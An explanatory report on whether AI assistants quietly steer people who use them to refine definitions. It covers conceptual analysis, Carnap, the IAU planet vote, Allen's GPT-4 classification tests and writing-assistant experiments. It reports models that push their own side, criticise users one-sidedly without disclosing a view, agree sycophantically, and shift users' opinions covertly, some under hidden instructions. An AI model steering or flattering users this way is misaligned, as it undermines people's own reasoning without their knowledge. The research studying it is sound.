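# Can AI assistants help people refine concepts without quietly steering the result?

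## What it means to refine a concept and to steer the result

Refining a concept means saying more exactly what a word covers, and sometimes changing what it covers. Lawyers do this when they draft statutes, and committees when they write policies. Many of them now do part of the work with an AI assistant, meaning a chatbot or writing tool built on a large language model. They ask it for a first definition, for cases that might break the definition, or for wording that a divided group can accept. An assistant that does these jobs influences the outcome, and people disagree about how large that influence is and how much it matters. Few studies have measured the effect on definitions themselves, and most of the evidence concerns how people sort cases or what opinions they hold.

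### Testing a definition against cases

One way to refine a concept is what philosophers call conceptual analysis, which means stating the conditions under which an existing concept applies and testing them against cases. *The Counterexample Game* (2026), a study in which language models attack and repair definitions, gives a small example, the definition of lying as saying something you don't believe. Its conditions are supposed to be necessary (every lie meets them) and sufficient (whatever meets them is a lie). An actor speaking lines on stage meets them and isn't lying, so they are not sufficient. The actor is a counterexample, a case that a definition wrongly includes or leaves out. A counterexample shows that the definition picks out a different set of things from the concept's extension, which is the set of things the concept applies to.

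In *Republic*, Plato has Socrates use the method on justice. Cephalus, a rich old man, says the great benefit of money is that it lets a good man die without owing sacrifices to a god or money to anyone. Socrates turns this into a definition of justice as telling the truth and paying back what one has received. He then tests the definition with a case in which a friend lends you weapons while sane, goes mad, and asks for them back. Cephalus agrees that returning them would pay the debt but would not be just, and that telling the man the whole truth would not be just either.

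His son Polemarchus takes over and revises the definition. Justice, he says, is giving each person what is due, and friends owe each other good and no evil. This handles the case of the weapons by changing a condition, which is better than adding "except to madmen"; *The Counterexample Game* likewise forbids its models to repair a definition merely by listing exceptions. But on this reading justice also means harming enemies, and people misjudge who their friends and enemies are. Polemarchus amends the definition again, so that a friend is someone who both seems good and is good. Socrates then argues that harming people makes them less just, and that justice cannot have this effect. Partway through this exchange, Polemarchus admits, "I no longer know what I did mean."

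The method depends on people being surer about the case than about the definition. Someone who was surer of the definition could keep it and hand over the weapons. People lack that certainty about a borderline case, which competent speakers classify differently or hesitate to classify, so whoever describes the case has some room to influence their judgment. Cephalus never offered a definition. Socrates worded it, chose the cases and decided when to move on. He did this openly, and Polemarchus could object at any step, but Socrates still had a great deal of influence over the answers because he asked the questions.

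### Replacing a concept with a better one

Analysis tries to capture a concept as people already use it. Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher of science and logic, was more interested in replacing concepts. In what he called explication, one starts from an unclear concept, uses examples to single out the use that matters, and puts a more exact concept in its place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap sets out his four criteria for a good replacement:

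- Similarity: the new concept preserves the intended uses of the old one.
- Exactness: it has clear rules, where possible within a precise language such as that of logic or mathematics.
- Fruitfulness: it helps people to state laws and to make connections with established theories.
- Simplicity: among candidates that do well on the other criteria, the simplest is best.

A refined concept's similarity to the original and its fruitfulness are both matters of degree, and they can conflict. For example, the everyday concept of a fish once applied to whales. Biologists excluded whales, which made the concept somewhat less similar to the everyday one but much more fruitful.

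Carnap himself applied the method to "confirmation" and found that scientists use the word for two concepts. Evidence E confirms hypothesis H absolutely when P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is above some fixed threshold. It confirms H incrementally when it raises the probability of H at all, so that P(H | E) is greater than P(H). Suppose a test result raises the probability of a rare disease from 1 percent to 20 percent. The result confirms the diagnosis incrementally, but not absolutely if the threshold is 90 percent. Two people could agree on every number and still argue about whether the test "confirmed" the diagnosis if each meant a different concept.

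The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that this sort of replacement changes the subject and leaves the original problem unsolved. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems come from the imprecision of ordinary words, and that a more exact language shows them to be confusions. On his approach, a concept has no single correct replacement, only replacements that suit a purpose better or worse. So when someone refines a concept with an assistant, checking the result for errors won't reveal whether something steered it.

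Refining concepts is part of a wider enterprise now called conceptual engineering, which involves assessing and improving concepts to say which ones we ought to use. Chalmers (2020), in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, divides the work into designing, implementing and evaluating concepts, and includes building new ones as well as fixing old ones. He also distinguishes keeping the old word from introducing a different one. This choice matters in practice because rules, penalties and habits of thought are already attached to the old word.

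Astronomers did conceptual engineering in public in August 2006. Telescopes had been finding bodies in the outer solar system comparable in size to Pluto, and the International Astronomical Union (IAU) wanted a definition of "planet" that could deal with them. Under the draft announced in an IAU (2006) press release on 16 August, a planet is a body that orbits a star, is neither a star nor a planet's satellite, and has enough mass for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape. The solar system would have had twelve planets: the familiar nine, the asteroid Ceres, Pluto's companion Charon, and a recently discovered body provisionally named 2003 UB313. The drafting committee had chosen roundness as the test, and nature determined only which bodies were round, though committee member Richard Binzel said that "Nature decides whether or not an object is a planet." Eight days later, the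 members meeting in Prague chose a stricter test. Their definition, in the IAU (2006) release on the votes, covers only bodies orbiting the Sun and adds that a planet must have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

That left eight planets. Pluto, Ceres and 2003 UB313 became "dwarf planets", which the resolution treats as a separate class. The main definition passed by a majority so large that nobody counted the votes, and the resolution on Pluto's new status passed by 237 votes to 157. Although nothing about the bodies had changed in those eight days, the drafters had changed a few words, and the definition of a planet now covered four fewer bodies than the one they first proposed.

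In *Gender and Race*, the philosopher Sally Haslanger (2000) starts from a political purpose and looks for a concept of "woman" that helps feminists identify and fight injustice. On her definition, roughly, someone is a woman if three conditions hold. First, people regularly observe or imagine her to have bodily features that they take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction. Second, the dominant ideology of her society marks people with those features as belonging in positions that are in fact subordinate. Third, these two facts contribute to her actually being subordinate in some respect.

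Haslanger accepts that a female whom nobody oppresses would not be a woman on her definition. She writes that such people "are not counterexamples to the analysis", because the category exists to pick out a pattern of oppression and they fall outside it. In conceptual analysis, the same case would count heavily against the definition. Critics can still ask whether her definition serves the purpose she gave it. Jenkins, in *Amelioration and inclusion*, argues that it marginalizes trans women and so fails by feminist standards. She proposes two concepts of woman, one for gender as social class and one for gender as identity. So people who redefine a word have to decide what the word is for before they can know which cases count against the new definition, and an assistant can influence that decision too.

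### Why an assistant's answers lean

In *Conceptual engineering using large language models*, Allen (2023) uses a large language model to test definitions of planet and woman. He describes such a model as a probabilistic system that generates a continuation of a given text. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of human writing, so that its continuations resemble that writing. They then train it further on sample answers and on ratings of its replies, until its continuations read like help from a competent assistant. Both stages affect the definitions it gives. If most writing about academic dishonesty is about copying, the assistant will tend to define cheating in terms of copying. If raters preferred tidy and confident answers, it will tend to give a tidy definition even when the concept is untidy.

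How much an assistant steers depends on the model. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) put 220 contested questions to six models, on subjects from student debt to wedding etiquette. They first made each model pick a side several times. The picks split evenly in only 13 of 1,320 combinations of model and question, so the leanings were mostly consistent rather than chance results. The paper uses a model's "position" to mean this forced choice and nothing deeper. The researchers then asked each question twice more, once as a user leaning towards each side. Two further models scored every reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the tested model's own side.

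Let *a* be the score when the user leans toward the model's side and *b* the score when the user leans away from it. The average, (*a* + *b*)/2, measures how strongly the reply favors the model's side regardless of what the user thinks. Half the difference, (*a* − *b*)/2, measures how closely the reply follows the user. A model that always sides with the user scores +4 and −4, so its own influence is 0 and the user's is 4. A model that always pushes its own side scores +4 both times, so its own influence is 4 and the user's is 0.

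When the researchers asked for the best case for a given side, all six models made it with almost no trace of their own views. When the user wanted help thinking a question through, all six moved toward their own side, though by very different amounts. On public policy, three mostly followed the user, Grok 4.6 pushed its own view the most, and two gave no verdict in about 88 percent of replies. Since every model could argue either side on request, Pradhan and colleagues conclude that training accounts for the difference, whether or not anyone intended it. Replies criticized the user's position one-sidedly 46 percent of the time when the user leaned against the model's side, and 16 percent when the user leaned with it. In 85 percent of the critical replies, the model never mentioned having a view of its own.

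The study used opinion questions, with one English prompt template for each kind of request, and measured the models' replies rather than what users went on to think, so it doesn't show that anyone's definition changed. Still, every model's replies favored its own side more than four times as strongly on moral questions as on policy ones, and a word like "cheating" is surely closer to the moral questions. A model that agrees with users may also still have a side of its own. One model followed users' political leanings almost perfectly, yet a simple classifier using its internal activity could identify the model's own side with 88 percent accuracy, against a baseline of 53 percent.

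### Steering as a comparison

A hypothetical school board has to define "cheating" for homework done with AI. The chair drafts a definition with an assistant and brings it to her colleagues. The assistant steered the result if three conditions hold. First, she would have settled on a different definition with the same facts and arguments but a different assistant, or none. Second, the difference comes from the assistant's own leanings or habits. Third, it came about in a way she did not notice or would not accept if she learned of it.

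The difference between two versions of a concept lies mainly in the extension, meaning which students each version covers. Wording is a poor guide to this, because changing a single adjective can reclassify half the class, and two versions with hardly a word in common can sort every student the same way. Experimenters can't send the same chair through the process twice, so they have to compare groups of people who worked with different assistants or with none. Working alone isn't a neutral baseline either, because without an assistant the chair might have copied the next district's policy, whose authors had leanings too.

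Telling the chair something she didn't know is different from steering her. Suppose the assistant mentions that the word processor on every school laptop already rewrites students' sentences by default, and she narrows her definition. She would have done the same had she learned this elsewhere, and she can name what changed her mind. Open argument is not steering either. If the assistant tells her that it would make disclosure the test, gives its reasons and says what opponents would reply, she can accept or reject the case on its merits. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) calls this rational persuasion, which relies on transparent goals, relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the listener's scrutiny.

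They contrast it with manipulation, which deliberately gets around a person's capacity to reason. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses a related definition, in which an AI system manipulates someone when it covertly steers them toward an objective it hides from them. Steering, as this report uses the word, doesn't require an objective. An assistant that habitually starts from copying can shift the board's definition even though nobody wanted it shifted, and the new definition might even be better. In their experiments on manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues gave their model a covert goal in every conversation, so their results are better evidence of what a model can do to people when instructed than of what an ordinary drafting session does to them.

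In the hard cases between open argument and steering, every reason an assistant gives may be sound and openly stated, yet the reasons it selects all favor one result. "The same facts and arguments" therefore has to mean all those within the chair's reach, not just those that came up. If she would keep her definition after also reading the cases and reasons that a different assistant would have raised, then she learned something. If she would drop it, she held it because of what the first assistant chose to show her.

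### Four routes to a different definition

An assistant can steer the result through its first draft. Two assistants might propose different definitions of cheating that both look reasonable. One might propose a wide definition, in which a student cheats by handing in homework that contains anything an AI tool wrote or changed. The other might propose a narrow one, in which a student cheats by handing in an AI tool's answers as her own and hiding this from the teacher.

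| What the student does | Wide draft | Narrow draft |
|---|---|---|
| Hands in an essay the assistant wrote and says nothing | Cheating | Cheating |
| Has the assistant explain a type of equation, then solves the problems alone | Not cheating | Not cheating |
| Lets the assistant correct the spelling in her own essay | Cheating | Not cheating |
| Writes in Spanish and has the assistant translate | Cheating | Not cheating |
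| Hands in an essay the assistant wrote, with a note saying so | Cheating | Not cheating |

The chair would probably think of the top two cases first, and both drafts handle those well, so a quick check would reassure her whichever draft she had. Later revisions might not make the drafts agree either. If she starts from the wide draft, a colleague objects about spelling and she adds an exception for spelling and grammar, but the definition still counts the student who translates as cheating. If she starts from the narrow draft, nobody has a reason to bring up spelling, and the first complaint is about students who attach a note and do no work. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first plausible answer one sees, could therefore lead the same board to different policies depending on which draft it started from.

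An assistant can also steer the result through the cases it offers. The chair asks for counterexamples to the wide draft and gets five, all about honest students in trouble over trivial help. Each is a fair case, and together they push her to narrow the definition. Five cases about students who learned nothing and went unpunished would push her to widen it. To notice the steering, she would have to think about the cases she didn't get, which is difficult to do during the conversation.

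The words the assistant suggests also matter. Suppose it suggests "substantial assistance" and the chair likes it. She takes the phrase to mean help with the ideas, but the assistant's later drafts use it to mean how much text the tool produced, so they count translation but not a borrowed thesis. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) describes this kind of mismatch with a request to make a poster "visually appealing for a five-year-old". The person wants bold shapes and little text, but the AI system produces bright colours and cartoons. Both readings fit the words, but the system doesn't state its reading, so the person has to infer it from the results. The paper presents a framework, not an experiment, so it explains how such a mismatch can arise but not how often it does. The mismatch is easy to see in a poster, but in a definition it may not appear until a teacher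 applies the rule to a student.

An assistant can also steer by agreeing. The chair types that it's cheating if AI wrote any of it, and asks whether that sounds right. The assistant calls this a clear and sensible standard and returns it in polished prose. Researchers call it sycophancy when an assistant fits its answers to what the user seems to believe or want, and they have studied it in separate experiments. Agreeing with the chair counts as steering even though the idea was hers, because the comparison is with what she would have settled on otherwise. A colleague might well have asked her about the student who writes in Spanish.

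## The case that assistants make definitions testable

Supporters of using AI assistants to refine concepts argue that the traditional method tests a definition on too few cases. Socrates tried a definition of justice on a handful, and the chair of the school board would probably do much the same with "cheating". An assistant can apply a definition to hundreds of cases in an afternoon and write down a reason for each answer. Allen argues that philosophers can't evaluate definitions on that scale by reflection alone, and that the written reasons help them see what to revise. On this view, people still decide what a concept should be, and the assistant shows them what their definition commits them to.

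Testing on this scale might also expose some steering. If the chair applied the wide and narrow definitions of cheating to two hundred descriptions of homework, she would soon find the cases where they give different results, no matter which draft her assistant had proposed first.

### From a definition to a yes or no

Philosophers disagree about what conceptual engineers change. Some say the meanings of words, and others say mental structures or social norms. Jennifer Nado says they change classification procedures, which are any methods for sorting things into those in a category and those outside it. One example is the rules a customs officer follows to decide what counts as food. In a passage that Allen quotes, she says conceptual engineering is "about how we should classify", and she thinks changing a word's meaning is an inefficient way to get people to classify differently. In her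 view, a procedure can be useful even if it leaves some cases open. This suits a school board, which mainly needs its teachers to treat the same homework in the same way.

Carnap imagined a machine that could follow such a procedure. In an essay of 1955, an investigator gives a robot a definition and a description of some individual, then asks whether the individual falls under the concept. Allen, in *Carnap’s Robot Redux*, presents language models as a way to build the robot. His method has four steps:

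1. A person supplies the concept's name and definition in ordinary words, together with the name of a thing and a short description of it.
2. The model writes a rationale. Allen's prompt asks for an argument that the thing falls under the concept, based only on the information in the definition.
3. A second prompt repeats all of this with the rationale added, and the model answers "positive" or "negative".
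4. After many such answers, the person compares them with an existing list. Allen used Wikidata, a free database of facts that volunteers edit.

### The 2023 test

Allen ran the method in October 2023 on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Today's models are far stronger, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the same design problems would arise with a newer model.

He tested three definitions of "planet": the one in the Oxford English Dictionary (OED), the IAU's draft of 16 August 2006 and the version its members adopted on 24 August. For "woman" he used the OED's "adult female human being", Haslanger's definition, and the Homosaurus's definition, which is based on self-identification. The Homosaurus is a vocabulary of LGBTQ+ terms. Each concept had 100 test entries, half of which Wikidata listed under the concept. The other half were near misses, which for "planet" were other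 objects too small to be stars, and for "woman" were people whom Wikidata listed as male, non-binary or trans men. The descriptions of the entries came from Wikipedia.

Allen measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement two sorters would reach by chance. If *p* is the share of entries on which they agree and *c* is the share expected by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). Half of the entries belonged to the concept, so guessing would match Wikidata about half the time, and *c* is 0.5. Agreement on 98 entries out of 100 gives (0.98 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.96.

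| Definition | Wikidata yes, GPT-4 no | Wikidata no, GPT-4 yes | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet, IAU 24 August | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Planet, IAU 16 August | 1 | 2 | 0.94 |
| Planet, OED | 1 | 3 | 0.92 |
| Woman, Homosaurus | 0 | 2 | 0.96 |
| Woman, Haslanger | 2 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Woman, OED | 2 | 2 | 0.92 |

These scores are excellent, but it is a little suspicious that they are so high for all six definitions, which are supposed to pick out different things. The IAU's final definition covers only bodies that orbit the Sun, and only eight bodies satisfy it. Allen's sample contained 50 entries that Wikidata lists as planets, so at least 42 of them should have failed if the definition were applied literally. GPT-4 rejected one. A sorter who applied the definition literally would have scored a kappa of at most 0.16.

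GPT-4 must have interpreted "the Sun" loosely or relied on what it had already learned about planets. Something similar probably happened with Haslanger's definition. Encyclopedia summaries rarely include whether their subjects suffer subordination, yet GPT-4 accepted 48 of the 50 women as meeting the definition. The high kappas show that GPT-4's classifications largely matched Wikidata's, but they are poor evidence that it applied the definitions it was given. Close agreement with an existing database may even be a bad sign when a definition is meant to change a concept.

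### Who was wrong?

The 18 disagreements are more informative than the scores. Allen read the rationale for each and judged that 12 came from errors in the database and six from errors by the model. He was the only judge, which he lists as a limitation. The same entries also came up under several definitions, so the 12 supposed database errors concern only six entries.

One of these is 2MASS J03552337+1133437, an object about 30 light-years away in the constellation Taurus. Wikidata listed it as a planet, but its description calls it a brown dwarf, an object heavier than a typical planet but too light to burn hydrogen as a star does. GPT-4 rejected it under all three definitions. Its rationale under the IAU's final version was that the description identifies the object as a brown dwarf, and so not a planet, and that there is no information that it orbits the Sun.

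Allen sided with the model here, and the correction would be useful to someone checking Wikidata. But the model's rationale is odd as a test of the definition. The definition doesn't mention brown dwarfs, so the first reason relies on outside knowledge that the model was prompted to leave aside. The second reason comes from the definition, but it would also exclude every planet around another star, and GPT-4 accepted those. Allen took the episode as a sign that the IAU's wording was a problem, since "a star" would have served better than "the Sun". The method's supporters hope to learn this sort of thing from a rationale.

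The other example is Waltraud Klasnic, an Austrian politician who governed the state of Styria from 1996 to 2005. Wikidata lists her as female, but GPT-4 classified her as not a woman under Haslanger's definition. According to its rationale, Klasnic probably met the second condition, about being marked out for subordinate positions, because she held an important and accepted role. That gets the condition backwards. The rationale's other point was that the description gave no information about her body or any subordination, and so wasn't enough to establish that she met the whole definition.

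Allen blamed the model for this one, citing the misreading and two clues that GPT-4 had overlooked in the description: "née", which introduces her birth name, and "Landeshauptfrau", the feminine form of the German word for a state governor. But these clues show only that Klasnic is a woman in the ordinary sense. Whether she is one in Haslanger's sense depends on whether she was subordinate in some respect, which can't be determined from the description. GPT-4 reasoned badly but still reached a defensible answer. A chair who looked only at the final answers would miss the bad reasoning, and one who looked only at the comparison with Wikidata would count the answer as a plain mistake.

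Some of the errors that Allen attributed to the database could equally be faults in a definition. Using the OED's definition, GPT-4 classified three small bodies that orbit beyond Neptune as planets. That definition covers "various rocky or gaseous bodies" that go around the Sun, so the simplest explanation is that it is too broad and the test found three counterexamples.

Later work with the same database suggests that such disputes are common. In *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements*, Allen and Groth (2025) had nine models judge 250 Wikidata statements as true or false, given a relevant Wikipedia summary. On average, the models rejected about 25 percent of the statements. One of the nine, GPT-4o, then read all the rationales, including its own, and classified about two-fifths of the rejections as disagreements about the meaning of a word. One model, for instance,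 denied that chocolate is "made from" sugar, on the grounds that sugar is an addition and not a primary ingredient. No human checked these classifications, so the proportion is uncertain. The chocolate case still shows why a person needs to interpret a mismatch, since someone has to decide what "made from" should cover before anyone can say whether the model or Wikidata was wrong.

### The tester has leanings too

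A test of this kind can itself steer the person who relies on it. In the first prompt, Allen asks only for an argument that the thing belongs to the concept. GPT-4 sometimes declined, as with the brown dwarf, but in other cases it argued from thin evidence. For an author who uses she/they pronouns, GPT-4 reasoned under the self-identification definition that the pronouns meant the author "may identify as a woman", and answered yes.

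The second prompt has the opposite effect. The model must answer "negative" if there isn't enough information to be sure, so anything with a short or vague description tends to fall outside the concept. This narrows the concept without anyone deciding to. Allen acknowledges that he didn't investigate the effect of forcing a yes or no, and suggests that a third answer, "undefined", might be better. He also didn't check how much the instruction to use only the definition affected the results.

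Suppose the chair tests her definition of cheating on 200 cases, and 40 of the descriptions don't say whether the teacher had allowed the use of AI. A line in the tool's prompt, which she has probably never seen, determines how it classifies those 40, and this could change her definition. If the tool treats unclear cases as not cheating, all 40 students come out as honest, and she may decide that her rule is too lenient and widen it. If it treats them as cheating, the same rule looks harsh and she might narrow it.

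Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, offer a partial remedy. They ask the model separately whether it can verify a statement and whether it can refute it. The answer is clear if the model can do only one. If it can do both, its knowledge is inconsistent, and if it can do neither, its knowledge is incomplete. For example, the model could neither verify nor refute the statement that America was discovered in 1492, because people differ over who discovered it.

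The study tested this method on two sets of factual questions and scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted items that really belong) and recall (the share of items that belong that were accepted). The average F1 for true and false statements rose by about six percentage points compared with asking once, but the method gave no answer when the two replies conflicted or were both inconclusive. Those cases would often be the most useful to someone drafting a definition, because they show where the wording or the description needs work. Nobody in this study was drafting a definition, though, so the method's benefit there is a reasonable guess.

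Models may also be less reliable on technical vocabulary than on familiar words like "planet". *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) used an international standard with 5,381 definitions to test whether models could tell correct definitions from falsified ones. As the title indicates, they could not do this reliably.

### Tools for mapping and questioning a concept

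Allen's method needs a finished definition and a list of correctly sorted cases. The school board has neither, nor do most people who ask an assistant for help. Several newer tools are meant for this earlier stage.

Haket and Daniels (2025), in *BERT's Conceptual Cartography*, map how people already use a word. Their tool uses BERT, a small language model, to turn each occurrence of the word in a body of text into a list of numbers that reflects its context, then groups the occurrences with similar numbers. In recordings of British conversations from 2012 to 2014, uses of "planet" fell into four groups: bodies in space, the Earth as something to save, someone who seems to come "from another planet", and exaggeration, as in "worst thing on the planet".

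The groups overlapped somewhat. Uses within a group had an average similarity of 0.92, where 1 means identical, and uses from different groups averaged 0.36. Haket and Daniels conclude that a revision aimed at astronomers could also affect the other uses. A map like this could warn the chair that parents and teachers use "cheating" differently, provided she used recent text. But the map only describes usage, and BERT's training on books and Wikipedia influences what it groups together. The researchers also did not test whether people write better definitions after seeing such a map.

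In *Agile Deliberation*, Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) measured a benefit from a tool that helps people define a concept for sorting images. The tool first breaks the concept into parts, which the user accepts or rejects, and then shows batches of borderline images. For "healthy food", one batch might show salads with creamy dressing. The user sorts the images and comments on them, and a model rewrites the definition to fit.

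Nine people at Google each defined one concept with the tool and another by hand, using an image search engine. The concepts were healthy food and "paid to play", a kind of clickbait that promises unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. After about 45 minutes of drafting, each person sorted 200 new images, and the researchers checked how well a model using the definition matched those choices. Definitions made with the tool raised F1 by 11 points for the clickbait and 10 for healthy food, compared with the short descriptions participants started from. Definitions made by hand raised it by 8 points for the clickbait but lowered it by 3 for healthy food. Participants also found that the tool took less effort, and all nine preferred it.

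The gains are encouraging, and they may have come from the tool's help in finding borderline cases. One participant said of working by hand, "sometimes I don't know what is the borderline for my definitions." People searching on their own tended to keep looking for the same kind of difficult image, while the tool showed people a wider range. But the comparison is small. For healthy food, the people working by hand also had much less room to improve, because they started from a description that already matched their choices well, at 0.82 against 0.48 for the people using the tool.

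We also can't tell from the study whether the tool steered anyone. Participants sorted the test images only after they had finished drafting their definitions. If an hour of considering borderline salads changed someone's idea of healthy food, it would have changed both their definition and the choices it was tested against, and the two would still match. Wang and colleagues had a related worry, so they gave each person two different concepts. They reasoned that defining a concept once would set its boundary and bias a second attempt.

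An assistant can also test a definition by challenging it. It can invent counterexamples, as the models in *The Counterexample Game* do, though the quality of those counterexamples is a separate question. In *Elenchus* (Allen, 2026), a person states what they accept and what they deny, and the model points out combinations that seem to conflict. The person can then withdraw a claim, refine it, or reject the challenge. The system records an inference only if the person has accepted it, and keeps a public history of every step.

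Allen tried this on a 350-word extract from PROV-O, a technical standard for recording where data came from. An expert who had helped edit the standard answered the model's seven challenges and withdrew one claim during the exchange. Six of the challenges matched real disputes among the standard's designers, according to a later history based on thousands of their emails. This shows that a model can produce sensible questions about a definition but, as Allen acknowledges, not that the questions reveal anything new, since the expert already knew about the disputes.

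Allen also identifies a weakness that matters more for steering, which is that the model may fail to raise a real conflict. The person can reject a spurious conflict and lose only a little time, but a missed one will go unnoticed, and the finished set of claims may have gaps where the model tends to miss conflicts.

Some supporters of testing would like the results to change how other people think. Allen suggests editing databases such as Wikidata to fit a newly proposed definition. Search engines and recommendation systems draw on these databases, so the edits would gradually shift what the word means to people who use those systems. Others hope to do something similar by removing bias from the models themselves. Either way, the philosopher who ran the tests would know that the concept had changed and could explain why, but most people who picked up the new version would have seen neither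 the definition nor the tests.

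## The case that suggestions steer people who feel in control

The case for testing assumes that people stay in charge of the result. Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, and his collaborators have found that people can lose some of that control without noticing. In their experiments, people who wrote with an AI assistant moved toward its side of a public issue, although they could change or reject everything it suggested. Most denied that it had influenced them. The experiments measured opinions and the content of short essays, so applying the findings to definitions requires a further argument.

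### Writing with a one-sided assistant

The group's first large experiment is now mostly of historical interest, because its assistant ran on GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest used a writing assistant that waited for them to pause and then suggested a continuation, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad.

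Both assistants roughly doubled the likelihood that people would argue the assistant's side. In a survey after the writing task, 45 percent of those who had used the positive assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. The negative assistant had a similar effect in the opposite direction. Both effects were small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers varied).

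Even people who spent four to six minutes on the task, which is plenty for the five sentences required, leaned toward the assistant's side in their writing. Those who finished in under 160 seconds leaned furthest, and some of them may have been in a hurry and accepted whatever appeared. On average, people wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting anything from the assistant.

This experiment didn't record people's opinions before they wrote, so it could compare groups but not measure how each person's opinion changed. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) went further with two experiments on 2,582 people. The researchers preregistered both, recording their plans before collecting the data.

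*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a first experiment in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another received suggestions of about 24 words at a time from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favor testing. A third read a list of the model's arguments, then wrote without an assistant. Everyone then rated their opinions on testing and on several unrelated topics, included to disguise the study's purpose, on a five-point scale.

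People who wrote with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its side than people who wrote alone. An average shift of half a point would result if half the people moved one step, for instance from "not sure" to leaning yes.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, took a liberal or conservative side depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, someone typed "In my view" and the assistant continued with the claim that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment. People who had the assistant moved from their earlier opinions toward its side, while people who wrote alone did not.

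Roughly three-quarters of the people who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". This may be because people are less likely to notice bias toward their own views. In the 2023 experiment, only 10 percent noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced when the assistant argued for what they already believed, compared with 30 percent when it argued against their beliefs. So a chair who already favors a strict definition of cheating would be unlikely to notice that her assistant favors one too.

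### More than new information

Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that writing with the assistant shifted people's views more than reading a list of the arguments did. If people had moved only because the assistant told them something new, which would be learning rather than steering, reading the arguments should have had as much effect. The researchers concluded that the assistant worked partly by getting people to put one-sided views into their own writing.

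The comparison is imperfect because people can skim a list, whereas a suggestion appears where they are already looking, so some of the difference may come from attention. The effect of the list wasn't purely learning either, because the list contained only arguments in favor of testing. Someone who also read the arguments against it might have moved back.

About 30 percent of the people with an assistant in the first experiment accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. Because they chose to refuse, they may have differed from the people who wrote alone, but this probably makes the result more convincing. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text, so the people who refused every suggestion in 2026 probably included more opponents of testing than average, which should have put them further from the assistant's side.

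The experiments weren't designed to explain the shift, but Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible explanations. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, to avoid the discomfort of inconsistency. They may have inferred their own opinions from what they had written, as they might infer someone else's. Or the assistant's points may have come to mind more easily when they answered the survey. The third explanation best fits the people who refused the suggestions, because they could remember a suggestion without using it. The first two could also apply to them if the suggestions influenced what they typed themselves.

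### From "What do I think?" to "Do I agree?"

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about social media with a one-sided assistant, then showed each person a replay of their session and asked what they had been thinking at each step.

People normally begin an essay by asking what they think about the topic and searching their memory for experiences and reasons. The assistant interrupted this by offering a suggestion within a couple of seconds of the writer pausing. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one participant said. Writers went from asking "What do I think about this?" to asking "Do I agree with this suggestion?" Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing.

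Participants agreed to suggestions easily. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of criticisms because "they weren't wrong". Fluent prose also made suggestions easier to accept, and two participants came to trust the assistant so much that they began accepting sentences without reading them to the end.

People personalized the suggestions they accepted by shortening them, adding an experience or changing a word, but they usually kept the main idea. One participant deleted "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society" because they weren't sure that the benefits outweighed the harms. The edit was thoughtful, but it left the claim that social media is good for society in place.

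Edits like this help explain why people felt in control. "I always thought that if I disagreed with it, I could take it back," said one participant, who recognized that the essay had moved away from their original neutral position. People could take back any sentence, but they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant suggested. Even people who rejected a suggestion could end up writing about its topic, because some felt the urge to argue with it. But three of the 19 participants found the assistant a constant intrusion, and one of them typed quickly to keep it from interrupting.

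Bhat and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in 1,291 recorded sessions. The sessions came from the 2023 experiment, so this analysis covers the same people and is not an independent replication. A language model sorted the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics, such as "Addiction and distraction". That topic made up 18.6 percent of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5 percent of the text in essays written with it. Across all topics and both assistants, how often a topic came up in the suggestions accounted for 85 percent of the variation in how much of the essays it filled. When the researchers counted only the words people had typed themselves, the figure was still 51 percent.

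Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds of writing about it by 3.97, or by 1.65 when counting only text that people typed themselves. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If a topic had a 20 percent chance of appearing in an essay (odds of 0.25), multiplying the odds by 3.97 would raise that chance to about 50 percent, and multiplying them by 1.65 would raise it to about 29 percent.

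These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence. The assistant continued whatever a person had just typed, so someone who began a sentence about teenagers and their phones would tend to get a suggestion about addiction. That person might have written about addiction anyway. Some topics are also common enough to appear in both the suggestions and the essays. The researchers say their work isn't strictly causal.

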